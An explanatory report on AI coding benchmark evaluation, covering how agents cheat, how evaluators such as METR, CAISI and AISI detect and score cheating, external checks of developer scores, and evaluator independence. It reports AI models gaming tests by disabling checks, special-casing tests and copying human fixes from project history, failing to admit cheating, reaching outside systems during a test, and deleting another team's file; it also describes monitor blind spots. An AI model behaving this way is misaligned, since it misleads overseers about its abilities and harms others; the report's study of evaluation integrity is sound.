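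It can be hard to tell cheating from a lucky pass. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old SWE-bench Verified logs and found five tasks, out of 498, that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. In one, the model had to fix a bug that set off one of the project's internal checks, and it turned the check off instead. A careless programmer might do the same in good faith, so a reviewer has to read the whole run and may still be unsure whether the model cheated.

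*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. This is sensible for scoring, because a copied answer is poor evidence of skill whatever the model's motive.

### When the testers leave the answer readable

Software projects keep a history of every change, and a benchmark's copy of a project may still contain changes made after the task's starting point, including the human fix. An agent that hasn't been told not to could browse that history, find the fix and copy it.

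The agent broke no stated rule, but the testers had left the fix in the environment by mistake, and exploiting a bug like that counts as cheating under METR's definition. One could object that programmers routinely read project history, and VentureBeat allows that some people would call the behaviour resourceful. CAISI's account of solution contamination suggests judging such cases by whether the agent would have had the same information in the situation that the benchmark imitates. Someone fixing a new bug can read how the code came to be written, so reading the older changes is ordinary work. Copying the later fix is cheating because that fix would not exist yet.

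This judgement is more about the score than the agent. Outside a test, a programmer who found the bug already fixed in a newer version of the project would be right to copy the fix. Without instructions, an agent may not know that the solution is off limits in a test. To learn whether a model knowingly breaks rules, testers have to state the rules first.

In some cases, it is unclear whether a model cheated. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 search a project's history and find a later change to the tests for the bug it was fixing, though not the fix itself. Seeing that change could help an agent pass, but the agent would still have to write the fix.

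### Copied answers in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro had this flaw. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's containers held each project's full history, and that Datacurve found agents using that history during the May 2026 audit. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed by copying the human fix on more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix on about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on none.

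In a talk, Shi gave the same 25% and 18% as the share of runs in which the two models *tried* to recover the fix. VentureBeat's version, which treats them as shares of passes, is probably right because it implies believable pass rates. If copied passes are 12% of Opus 4.7's runs and 18% of its passes, it passed about 67% of its runs. The same calculation gives 48% for Opus 4.6. However, Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, so 12% is roughly 11 runs, and a language model made the judgements.

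Subtracting every copied pass would overcorrect, because a model may copy a fix it could have written itself. When Scale AI blocked access to GitHub for the unnamed model that had copied 351 solutions, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. If the same held for Opus 4.7, preventing copying would lower its score by about 4 points rather than 12.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found the same weakness when it set up its own SWE-bench Pro leaderboard. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the repair. CAIS now gives the agent a fresh history containing only the starting code, restores the original history only for grading, and blocks access to GitHub from the container. It also contributed fixes to Harbor, the framework it used to run the benchmark, but warns that Harbor's official copies of the tasks may remain unrepaired, so even a score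 from after the repair may come from an agent that could read the answers.

No developer appears to have reissued an old SWE-bench Pro score with the copied passes removed. CAIS's results are the closest thing to a correction, and they don't show a clear pattern of inflation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's setup, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness, lower than OpenAI's 57.7%, although Datacurve never caught that model copying. Differences in harness and noise could account for gaps of this size, so it's impossible to tell from them how much copying added to the original scores.

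### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a time horizon even more than a percentage score. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same simple harness. METR then estimated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
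|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress.

Suppose a model attempts a task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 2/6 (33%) if cheating counts as failure, 5/6 (83%) if it counts as success, and 2/3 (67%) if the tester drops those runs. Its success rate without cheating depends on how many of the three cheating runs would have succeeded honestly, which nobody observed.

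Counting cheating as failure tends to underestimate the model because it assumes the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes the model could have solved them all, and gives credit for finding a loophole as if it were engineering. It also pushes the estimate far beyond the length of METR's tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so a figure of 270 hours is almost entirely extrapolation.

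Dropping the runs in which the model cheated is fair only if it cheats equally often whether or not it could solve the task. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, too many of the remaining runs are ones that went well, and the estimate is too high. Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. That explains the implausible upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

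METR endorsed none of the three figures because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Even the 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, since any cheating that METR missed would have inflated it. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable guess, but it is less reliable than a measurement, since cheating can inflate other benchmark scores too.

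GPT-5.4 had apparently caused a smaller version of the same problem. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives its time horizon as 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. METR lists GPT-5.4 as added in April 2026. However, the article is AI-generated, takes both figures from an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. If the figures are right, GPT-5.4 was either ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, or well behind it, depending on how cheating was scored.

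Closing the loophole and running the model again, as Scale AI did by blocking GitHub, is a better remedy than any scoring rule. But this takes time and works only for loopholes the testers have found.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents from different developers cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results, including several from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

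| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's notion of cheating is broader than METR's and includes harmful shortcuts that have little to do with inflating a coding score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

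Each of the 25 scenarios counts for four percentage points. A model at 4.1% might cheat nearly every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere, or occasionally in many. The gap between 1% and 60% is too wide for a few unusual scenarios to explain, but a different set could easily change the order of models that are a few points apart. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how typical they are.

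How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. With a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, they cheated 8.5% of the time, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. Four models cheated more when warned, but this could be chance because each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions.

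Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

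Some tasks are more likely than others to lead an agent to cheat. AISI once set a hacking task that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model kept trying to get round this, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Ordinary work is less likely to prompt this kind of behaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to on about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. That figure covers a wider range of misbehaviour than cheating, but it is still far below the rates in most of these tests.

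GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen in a public model, and five months later its successors had the lowest rates on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have trained its models not to cheat. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. But METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, and METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean models had learned to avoid detection.

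### How evaluators look for cheating

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. If a run passes by cheating and isn't flagged, it still counts as a pass. AISI also combines a language model with human review, and describes its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

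Language models are still poor at finding exactly where a cheat occurred. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Meta that uses 169 records of agents doing AI research. A typical record is over a million characters long and contains a single cheating command among hundreds of normal ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing cheating commands and flagging normal ones, and all but one of the others scored below 53. Pinpointing the command is harder than noticing that something is wrong with a run, and Meta inserted most of the cheats artificially, so the score doesn't mean that a third of cheats go unnoticed.

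Asking the model whether it cheated is even less reliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating action. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Epoch AI seals the environment by removing the code's later history and blocking the network, which avoids much of the work of investigating cheating. SWE-bench's grader restores the original tests before running them, so when CAISI saw five models edit the tests, the edits had no effect. But sealing an environment takes preparation. CAISI had left the internet on so that agents could install software, and o3 used it to read the fixed code on two tasks. CAIS also warns that stronger models may find ways to cheat that its fix doesn't block.

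*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent could still exploit one that the designers overlooked.

Even a good check can miss enough cheating to distort a close comparison between models. Suppose a model honestly solves 50% of tasks and passes another 20% by cheating. Without a check, it scores 70%. A check that catches four-fifths of the cheating brings that down to 54%, still four points above an equally capable model that never cheats.

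Scores published without any check are much less certain. In Kouremetis's study, models given no warning passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% when passes obtained by cheating were excluded. The worst-affected model's score was about five times too high. These were hacking challenges with solutions available online, so the inflation on a sealed coding benchmark should be much smaller. But no standard adjustment can correct an unchecked score, because some models cheat constantly and others hardly ever. When models could read the history on SWE-bench Pro, a Claude model's lead of a few points over a GPT model could have come entirely from copied fixes.

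## Checking a developer's scores from outside

A model's lead in a launch table can come from real skill, a better harness, a lucky run or copied fixes, and the table looks the same in every case. Outsiders have four ways to check it. People call all of them "verification", although they answer different questions:

| Check | What the outsider does | What a good result supports | What stays open |
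|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Repeats the test with the developer's own harness, effort and limits | The developer reported its score accurately | Whether the tasks are sound and the setup is fair to other models |
| Common-settings test | Runs several models on the same tasks in one harness | One model beats another under those conditions | Whether the developer's own figure was right |
| New-task test | Uses different or private tasks | The gain extends beyond the published tasks | Whether the developer's own figure was right |
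| Records audit | Reads the developer's logs, task results and run counts | The runs were honest, complete and correctly counted | Whether the model does as well on other work |

Replicating a developer's score is hard because it requires the developer's exact setup, which may differ from the official test. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic used modified tasks and modified grading for Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Anyone who reran the official version would have run a different test from Anthropic's.

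Most outside results are therefore common-settings tests, even when they match the developer's figure. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI measured 95.00% in its own runs (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 84.3% for the same model and Vals AI measured 80.52%. This gap doesn't show that either made a mistake, since outside evaluators also disagree with each other. For Claude Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 91.4% and Vals AI (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026) measured 85.02%. If both ran the full benchmark, the choice of tasks can't explain the difference, and the remaining explanations are the harness, the limits and run noise.

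An audit of a developer's records can catch errors that a new run would miss. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the label on figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". An outsider trying to replicate that result from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

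CAISI has audited its own records for cheating, using a method described in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Three language models read the log of each run, along with an explanation of the task and examples of cheating on that benchmark. Each gives its confidence, from 1 to 10, that the model cheated, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them. CAISI counts a case of cheating if the average confidence is at least 5.

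CAISI found in its SWE-bench Verified logs that agents passed at least 0.1% of runs by looking up or installing newer versions of the code. Removing those passes would lower its average software score by about a tenth of a point, much less than the noise between runs. This is good evidence about CAISI's scores but little evidence about a developer's, because the developer's setup may be easier to cheat in and outsiders rarely see its logs.

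Outsiders can partly check a developer's scores using published results for each task. The AIMS grid for SWE-bench Verified contains 67,000 such results, enough for anyone to make the paired comparisons that a launch table doesn't allow. Readers can't tell from these results how an agent passed a task or whether the developer left out its worse runs.

### How the main outside scorers work

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself but takes its DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard. Datacurve is separate from the developers, so these are still outside measurements, but a DeepSWE score that appears on both sites is a single measurement.

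Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests, which the company runs itself and lists in *Claude Fable 5.1*. Two are coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, and the others cover subjects such as office work, physics and scientific research. The company also has a Coding Agent Index, which it used in *Opus 5* (2026) to score Opus 5 inside Claude Code.

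Vals AI publishes its effort setting, output limit and margins of error. Its Terminal-Bench 2.1 results cover 267 attempts, three at each of 89 tasks.

| Scorer | Coding benchmark | Origin of the scores | Harness, effort or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified (484 tasks) | Own runs | A simple common harness; some results in Claude Code and Codex |
| Epoch AI | DeepSWE | Copied from Datacurve | mini-SWE-agent, four runs per task |
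| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 | Own runs | Five effort levels for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Vals AI | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Own runs | Maximum effort for Claude Fable 5.1, three runs per task |
| Vals AI | SWE-bench Verified | Own runs | mini-SWE-agent for the top entries |
| CAIS | SWE-bench Pro | Own runs | Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line |

Scale AI runs SWE-bench Pro under standard settings on both public and private tasks. SWE-rebench steadily adds recent tasks, so it can test models on new problems. Terminal-Bench's runs are public, which made the LessWrong reanalysis possible and lets outsiders audit the records to a limited extent.

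Terminal-Bench and Scale AI both receive money from developers whose models they rank. Artificial Analysis has a different kind of tie to a developer, because it worked with Anthropic to test Claude Fable 5.1 before its release.

### From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. The first three rows below come from the launch table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The outside score for the new model is from Artificial Analysis, as quoted in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026).

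| Test | Reported by | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Anthropic | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Anthropic | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Anthropic | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 |
| Intelligence Index 5.0 | Artificial Analysis | 49 or 50 | 65 | 15 or 16 |

The claim of a large overall improvement holds. Five tests in Anthropic's launch table also appear in the index in some version: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench (business workflows), AA-Briefcase (office work) and Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions). Using the rubric score for AA-Briefcase, Anthropic's gains on the five range from 4.6 to 22 points and average about 14, roughly in line with the rise in the index. The gain on Terminal-Bench-Science is also unlikely to be due to chance. It is more than three times its standard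 error, which would be 5 to 6.4 points based on Anthropic's earlier standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

An outsider can't use the index to confirm the two coding gains separately, because it averages coding with seven other tests and doesn't include FrontierSWE. Checking the FrontierCode gain would require access to Cognition's private tasks. If version 2.0 has about as many tasks as the first version's 150, the standard error of the gap is roughly 6 points without pairing results by task, so the 16.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

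Some of the gain comes from extra computing. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens in the index tests, compared with 110 million for Fable 5.1 at the effort level where it scored 50. The cost per task rose from $10.85 to $26.54, even though Anthropic had cut its token prices by a fifth. A user with a fixed budget would probably see a smaller improvement than the index suggests.

OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 67.4% on DeepSWE, and Anthropic reported 74.3% for Fable 5.2. The 6.9-point difference isn't a measured gain, so it doesn't offer another check, because the scores come from different companies' tables and Anthropic's is from an unnamed harness.

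Comparing scores from different versions of an index could make the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 look like a decline. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on an older version of the Intelligence Index in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5.0. Fable 5's score went from 64.9 in June to 60 in July and 62 in September, probably because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between.

### The same upgrade on other tasks

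More outsiders tested the earlier step from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Two of them, Mercor and Snorkel AI, used their own tasks. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, reports its results in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Its tasks cover building and connecting systems, and observability, which is the work of diagnosing running software from its logs and measurements. Ehrenberg (2026) reports the scores on Snorkel AI's benchmark in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*.

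| Test | Reported by | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | 82.7% | 84.3% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor | 45.3% | 65.5% | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, working code | Snorkel AI | 39.8% | 46.5% | 6.7 | about 7.5 |
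| Senior SWE-Bench, working code of good quality | Snorkel AI | 25.0% | 29.1% | 4.1 | about 7 |

The standard errors assume no pairing. Mercor's standard error comes from its published margins of about ±6 points, treated as 95% intervals. The others assume one run per task, with roughly 90 tasks in Senior SWE-Bench.

Mercor's result is strong evidence that Fable 5 improved on tasks outside Anthropic's launch table. Snorkel AI's gains are smaller than their standard errors, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim. They don't contradict Mercor's result either, because the gap between 20.2 and 6.7 points is only about one and a half standard errors.

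Mercor ran Opus 4.8 at high effort rather than maximum, which probably didn't lower its score much. Claude Opus 5, a later model, scored 89.8% at high effort and 88.4% at maximum when Vals AI tested it on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, according to The Decoder.

Comparisons between companies' models depend much more on the test. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21.4 points in the developers' own SWE-bench Pro figures and by 24.7 points on APEX-SWE. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 produced working code on 56.8% of tasks and Fable 5 on 46.5%, but Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9% when the code also had to be of good quality. An outside test can therefore support a developer's claim about its own models without showing which company's model is best.

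### Gains that shrink

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Its launch table compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
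| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index 1.4 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 1.9 |

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the largest gain, because the tasks are internal. The gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about 2.4 standard errors if each model ran once on each of the 66 tasks. On DeepSWE, the gain is too small to distinguish from noise.

For the FrontierCode comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". FrontierCode grades those same qualities. OpenAI says it didn't tune the instruction for the benchmark, and Codex users get a similar one. Still, some of the 5.8-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the instruction rather than the model, and only a run of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instruction could show how much.

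The Coding Agent Index, the outside measurement in the table, weakens GPT-6 Astra's claim to first place. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 67.2, both slightly above GPT-6 Astra. However, an index can fail to show a real gain if its tests have become too easy. The leading scores on DeepSWE were already close together, and GPT-6 Astra's largest improvements were on tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed most tasks.

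There was also mixed support for the claim in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 "advances the frontier in coding". Fable 5.1 scored 4.5 points higher than Fable 5 in Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 11.3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table. But in the same table it scored 2.5 points lower on DeepSWE and 2.6 points lower on FrontierCode's main set. Those drops could be due to chance. The results support an improvement at command-line work but not a general improvement in coding.

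Vellum lists Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while OpenAI's table lists it at 44.5%. The cause of the difference is unknown, but it affects the size of Fable 5.1's gain, which would be 13.8 points using Vellum's figure.

### When another model gives the answer

Claude Fable models have safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers a *fallback*, in which an older Claude model answers instead, and an outside scorer has to decide whether to count the older model's answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators accepted fallback answers, and much lower when they counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately.

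Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the fallback helped in 23 of 267 runs. The score was 85.02% (227 passes) with those runs counted normally and 79.03% (211 passes) with all of them counted as failures, so 16 of the 23 had passed. Fable 5 had 215 passes in June. With the fallback runs counted normally, Fable 5.1 gained 12 passes over Fable 5, fewer than the 16 that depend on how Vals AI treats the fallback.

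Fewer refusals might also explain some of the gain. Refusals led to a fallback in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench runs in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 and 8.6% in Vals AI's tests of Fable 5.1. The two testers used different setups, so this is only a possibility. Fewer refusals would help users whose work triggers the safeguards, but would not be an improvement in coding ability.

The choice matters even more on tasks close to cybersecurity. On SRE Bench, the fallback model was used in 195 of 262 runs, and Fable 5.1's score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% when Vals AI counted those runs as failures. Across Vals AI's whole index, the score fell by only about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%. The most useful score for a buyer is one that treats refusals the way their own software would, while someone studying the model itself needs to know how many answers came from another model.

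### SWE-bench Pro: 60% or 80%?

The largest disagreement between outside and developer-reported scores appears to be on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reported 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, and later models have scored higher. Morph, which makes tools for coding agents, compared the leading figures in October 2026. The best developer-reported score was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, while the best on Scale AI's standardised public leaderboard was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

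Morph attributes the spread to harnesses and different sets of tasks. It omits the most obvious difference, that the two scores belong to different models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were among the models with no entry on Scale AI's leaderboards. A leaderboard without some of the strongest models will have a lower top score even if its settings are fair.

Evidence from several sources gives a rough idea of how much each factor can matter:

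| What changes | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, developer-reported | 36.5 |
| Harness and other test settings | CAIS and the developer, for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 3, in opposite directions |
| Effort | Claude Opus 5 at low and high effort, on Vibe Code Bench | 13.1 |
| Access to GitHub | One unnamed model, before and after Scale AI blocked it | Up to 15.6 |
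| Private tasks | Muse Spark 1.1 on Scale AI's public and private sets | 10.0 |

The differences can't be added together because they come from different models and, in one case, a different benchmark. The first also includes any changes Anthropic made to its test setup between the two models. The second row is the most relevant because it compares scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and it gives no sign that developers' scores are generally 20 points too high. GPT-5.5's developer-reported score is also 58.6%, so a model can score near 60% without an outside tester using stricter settings.

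Scale AI's later results on the repaired benchmark support the same conclusion. Even the weakest system it tested scored 87.2% without internet access, so strong models can evidently solve most of these tasks without looking up the answers. The difference between the models therefore probably accounts for the largest part of the gap between 61.5% and 80%, though copied fixes or high effort may have added several points to the developers' scores on the old version.

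To find out what explains the difference in scores, Scale AI could run Claude Fable 5 on the original 731 tasks in its own standard harness at Anthropic's effort setting, then change one condition at a time. If the model scored 77% on the first run, the harness would account for three points of the difference. If it then scored 70% at medium effort, effort would account for another seven.

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51.5% on the private tasks, ten points below its score on the public ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but the private tasks might also be harder. Testing an older model, trained before the public tasks appeared, on both sets would help distinguish these explanations.

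### Cost, delay and changing models

Outside testing of the strongest models is expensive. The Decoder reported in June that one full run of the Intelligence Index cost nearly $10,000 for Claude Fable 5 and just under $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. Older coding benchmarks are cheaper. In Vals AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 and took under ten minutes per task, or about $645 for all 500 tasks. Running two models ten times each at that price would still cost about $12,900. Outsiders therefore tend to run each task only a few times, often too few to check a claimed gain of one or two points.

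Outside results may arrive on launch day, much later or not at all. Vals AI published its first Fable 5 results on the day of the model's release, and Snorkel AI's followed four weeks later. Claude Opus 5, released in July, still had no score on Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro leaderboards in late October. By then Anthropic had released newer models, so even a careful check would have come too late for many buyers. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after launch, which would have stopped most outside tests.

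The system behind a model's name can change between the developer's test and the outsider's. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch to block fewer harmless requests. A later test could give a different score even if the model's underlying ability hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that output in ChatGPT may differ slightly from output in its benchmark runs, because the system prompts and tools differ. It also says the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one it tested.

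If a developer changed a model without announcing it, outsiders would have trouble distinguishing the change from normal variation between runs. One way to check is to rerun the same tasks regularly with the same settings, which requires a stable test setup and a stable model name. Epoch AI helps with the test setup by giving each revision a version number and stating whether it expects scores to change.

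Outside testing also can't fix a public benchmark that models have already learned. In Vals AI's final results for SWE-bench Verified, from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00%, or 485 of 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in 82 of the 500. Even if Opus 5 solved every other task, it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may be good guesses, but others probably relied on memorised details. The outside run confirms that the model can score 97%, but the score is still weak evidence of how well it fixes unfamiliar bugs. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

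Private tasks avoid this problem only while they stay private. To test a model that runs on the developer's servers, an outsider has to send it the tasks. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* lists data retention as one obstacle to outside testing of Fable 5. Anthropic is introducing an option for business customers that keeps the stored data on their own systems. Until that option is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without retention.

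## Testing before release and the evaluator's independence

Most outside evaluators test models that customers can already use, so their results come too late to affect the decision to release. Some get access earlier. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes summaries of tests METR ran before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A bad result before release can still lead the developer to delay the model or add safeguards.

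A developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does, which makes the release date less important. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough because models can be dangerous before public deployment. A model that writes code for its developer may also be helping to build its successor during that time. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, it looked at the company's research as a whole rather than at one upcoming model.

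### What the evaluator needs

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model it planned to release. Results from an earlier checkpoint might not apply to the released model. METR also received a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. A model with safeguards may refuse some harmless coding tasks because they look like hacking, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to skill. Customers get the version with safeguards, so an evaluator ideally tests both.

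OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how language models reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and helped METR decide that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean either that it noticed less often or that it noticed without saying so.

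OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex as well, since trouble with the harness could otherwise look like poor coding.

The evaluator also needs enough time. Running each of METR's 228 tasks six times produces 1,368 runs. If one in ten looks suspicious and a reviewer needs half an hour to read each one, the review takes about 68 hours. A tight deadline may leave no time to close a loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

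Only the developer's staff can answer some questions, such as whether the training data included the evaluator's tasks. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. OpenAI updated its answers to a similar questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators need confidentiality too, because they usually have to send their private tasks to the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and that current arrangements protect evaluators poorly. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to protect developers' secrets. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

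### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask separately who pays, who chooses the tests, who can block or cut the published text, and what the evaluator has to accept without checking.

AI companies give METR access to models and free tokens. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so the free tokens are probably a small benefit by comparison. Access is harder to replace, because no donor can supply an unreleased model. An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still worry about whether that company will invite it back.

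Personal ties can also affect an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that by the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. These ties are a good reason to want evidence that others can check, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

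A developer could steer an evaluator towards tests that suit its model. METR used its own time-horizon tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its choice of tests was independent of the developer. METR's work on Anthropic relied more on the company's own measurements.

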